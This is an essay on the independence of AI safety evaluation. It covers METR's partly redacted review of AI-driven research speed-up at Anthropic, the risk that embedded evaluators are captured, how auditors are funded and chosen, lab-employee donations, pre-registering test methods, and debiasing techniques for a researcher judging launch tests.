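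In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The report also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about this, Anthropic declined to share the missing material. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote on the company's behalf that publishing it could help other developers move faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

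Even so, METR's access revealed uncertainty in Anthropic's estimate that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

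The public sentence was defensible, as was Ruth's phrase about isolated results "possibly owing to grading error". Readers without the private report could not tell how close the figure was to two. This is one good example of an outside reviewer catching reassuring wording, but there is no public example yet of an embedded evaluator changing a decision to release a model.

### Could the reviewers be captured too?

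Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

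Friendships don't prove that METR's judgment is biased, and it published its uncomfortable finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. But reviewers who think like Ruth are less useful, even if they are honest. Suppose Ruth misses 40% of real dangers. If a reviewer also misses 40%, but for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 16%. If the reviewer shares her outlook and misses 80% of the dangers she misses, together they miss 32%.

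In September Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The example is awkward because the best-known complaints about capture came from such supervisors at the New York Fed. Those supervisors also had the backing of a government agency that could punish a bank, whereas METR can publish its findings but can't stop a launch.

The NRC's rules suggest some precautions. An embedded evaluator could stay at one lab for only a year or two, own no shares in it, and agree not to take a job there for some time afterwards, since hoping to be hired would give them a reason to please the company. A few colleagues who never visit the lab could also check the evaluator's conclusions from the files.

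### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that an evaluator should not own equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading lab.

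Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the partnership, saying that money from a shared pool or the government would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Factories in the state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes how Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues put a random half of 473 factories under different rules. They assigned each factory in that half an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

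Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together.

This is probably the strongest evidence for any remedy discussed here, since it comes from a randomised trial with working professionals. But many of the Indian auditors were probably lying, and changing incentives can stop lies more easily than it can correct sincere mistakes. It is also easier to check a smoke reading by measuring again than to find out who was right about Ruth's model.

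Who chooses the evaluator may matter more than who pays for the evaluation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees that nuclear companies pay, but a plant can't pick its inspector or stop paying because of a bad report. The table shows how the same reasoning applies to AI labs.

| Who pays | Who would probably choose the evaluator | What a harsh evaluator might lose |
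|---|---|---|
| The lab | The lab | The next contract |
| A pool that all labs must pay into | An independent body | Little, unless the labs control the pool |
| The government | A public agency | Political support |
| Charitable donors | The lab and the evaluator together | Access to the lab, and perhaps donations |

Anthropic has proposed a system similar to the one in the second row. In June 2026 it called for a law requiring every large developer to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient one. The commitments of December 2026 contain nothing like this, and each company will hire its own auditor.

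### Donations from lab employees

Charitable funding avoids payments from the lab but can depend on donations from its staff. Anthropic's employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock to charity, before the company's match. Weinberg describes "enormous riches about to hit nonprofits" in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Many of the donors care about AI risk, so some of the money will presumably go to groups that study it, although nobody has published the share.

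Suppose a safety group spends $10 million a year, and $6 million of that comes from people at one lab who each give a fixed number of shares. If the share price falls 10%, the group loses $600,000, so it has the same kind of interest in the share price as Ruth. It could lose much more if it publishes a report that angers the donors.

Donors can also change the field without pressuring anyone. If ten groups think labs can make AI safe, ten others want the labs to stop, and all have equal budgets, lab employees who triple the budgets of the first ten will give that side three-quarters of the money and let it hire three times as many researchers. The same selection effect changes opinion inside a lab, but through hiring rather than funding.

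Medical research gives some reason for concern. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. But a manufacturer can often influence a study's design, which an individual donor usually can't.

Donations from lab employees also differ from donations from the lab itself, because some employees are very worried about AI and may want to pay for criticism that they can't voice themselves. If safety groups refused their money, some useful research would never happen. It would be more practical for a group to limit how much of its budget comes from any one lab's staff, sell donated shares at once and ask for several years' funding in advance. It could also publish how much it receives from each company's employees,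 since outsiders know little about this now. In late 2025 an Anthropic employee who had helped colleagues plan their giving said that some very large donations were under way, but that the details were mostly confidential.

### Deciding before the results arrive

Ruth has several reasonable ways to analyse her ten runs. She could drop the two she thinks the script graded too generously, count only the standard test, use a stricter definition of success, or average the new results with older ones. If she chooses after seeing the results, she can pick the one that lets the launch go ahead and sincerely believe it is the best.

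Suppose the model is dangerous, and each of five reasonable methods has a 30% chance of making it look safe. If Ruth has to choose a method in advance, there is a 30% chance that the model passes. If she can choose after seeing the results, the chance that at least one method passes it is 83% (one minus 0.7 to the fifth power). The real figure would be lower because the methods overlap, but choosing in advance would still reduce the risk.

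Medical researchers have tried written commitments on a large scale. Since 2000, US rules and journals have increasingly required them to register a trial's main outcome before it starts. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. The drop is so large that registration probably explains part of it, though treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

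A useful commitment has to cover the decisions Ruth would otherwise make under pressure. "We will not release a dangerous model" settles none of them. A better rule would require the lab to run the test ten times with the best available tools. If two or more scores were above the threshold, the lab would have to delay the launch until the trial with volunteers was complete. The rule would also specify who can throw out a run because of a grading fault, and require that person to examine the logs without knowing the score.

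It is reasonable for Anthropic not to fix all its tests years in advance, because a bad rule could lead it to block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. But a lab can often write a rule for its next launch even if it can't write one for the next three years.

A company can also rewrite its commitments. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise in the version it adopted in February 2026, and defended the change with its usual argument about less careful rivals.

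Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons, and it did face stronger competition than in 2023. A company shouldn't keep a promise if it has good reason to think that doing so will make the world more dangerous. But this promise was useful only if the company would keep it under competition. The leaders who dropped it owned stock that a long pause would probably have hurt, and they worked among people who believed they faced a dangerous rival. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change made under these conditions is justified or a rationalisation.

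Publishing a commitment doesn't guarantee that people will keep it, either, so someone has to check. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had not reported their outcomes as planned.

A lab could make its commitments harder to rewrite by delaying any weaker rule until after the next launch, or by requiring people who own no stock to approve it. It could also publish how its latest model would have done under the old rule. These ideas seem sensible, but nobody appears to have tested them.

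### What one employee can do

The researcher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 published their views beforehand and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. They also agreed with the company that they could write freely about AI as long as they made clear that they spoke only for themselves. They need approval only to write about their own work there, though they tell the communications team about other writing they plan to do. If they can't write as much as they want to, they will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

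They also planned to keep their spending and financial commitments low enough that they could comfortably leave the company or see its stock lose its value. They wanted to be able to withstand a similar loss across AI stocks in general, because they already owned shares in other companies whose value depends on AI.

No study appears to have tested whether precautions like these keep a lab employee's judgment independent. The written record has the clearest use, because friends can compare it with what the researcher says in 2028. Savings make it easier for the researcher to act on a worry, but not to notice one. Outside friends may help, but in the debating experiment an hour of listening to the other side did not undo people's bias towards their own side. All of these steps depend on the researcher's own judgment.

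There is better evidence for considering the opposite view. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People usually find more faults in a study when they dislike its results. Asking participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible made no difference. But the bias disappeared when they had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

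In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried something similar with students playing the two sides of a lawsuit over a road accident. They asked some of the students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The students had a side and some money at stake, which makes them a little more like Ruth, but their negotiation lasted half an hour and she has worked at the lab for three years.

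Ruth could use this method in an afternoon. She would first ask herself whether she would have suspected the grading script if the two doubtful runs had scored below the threshold. If not, she should examine the seven runs that did score below it just as closely, because a faulty script could also have marked a dangerous answer as harmless.

Ruth would probably benefit more from thinking of two or three good reasons why the model might be dangerous than from making a long list. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that people asked to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because thinking of ten was so hard.
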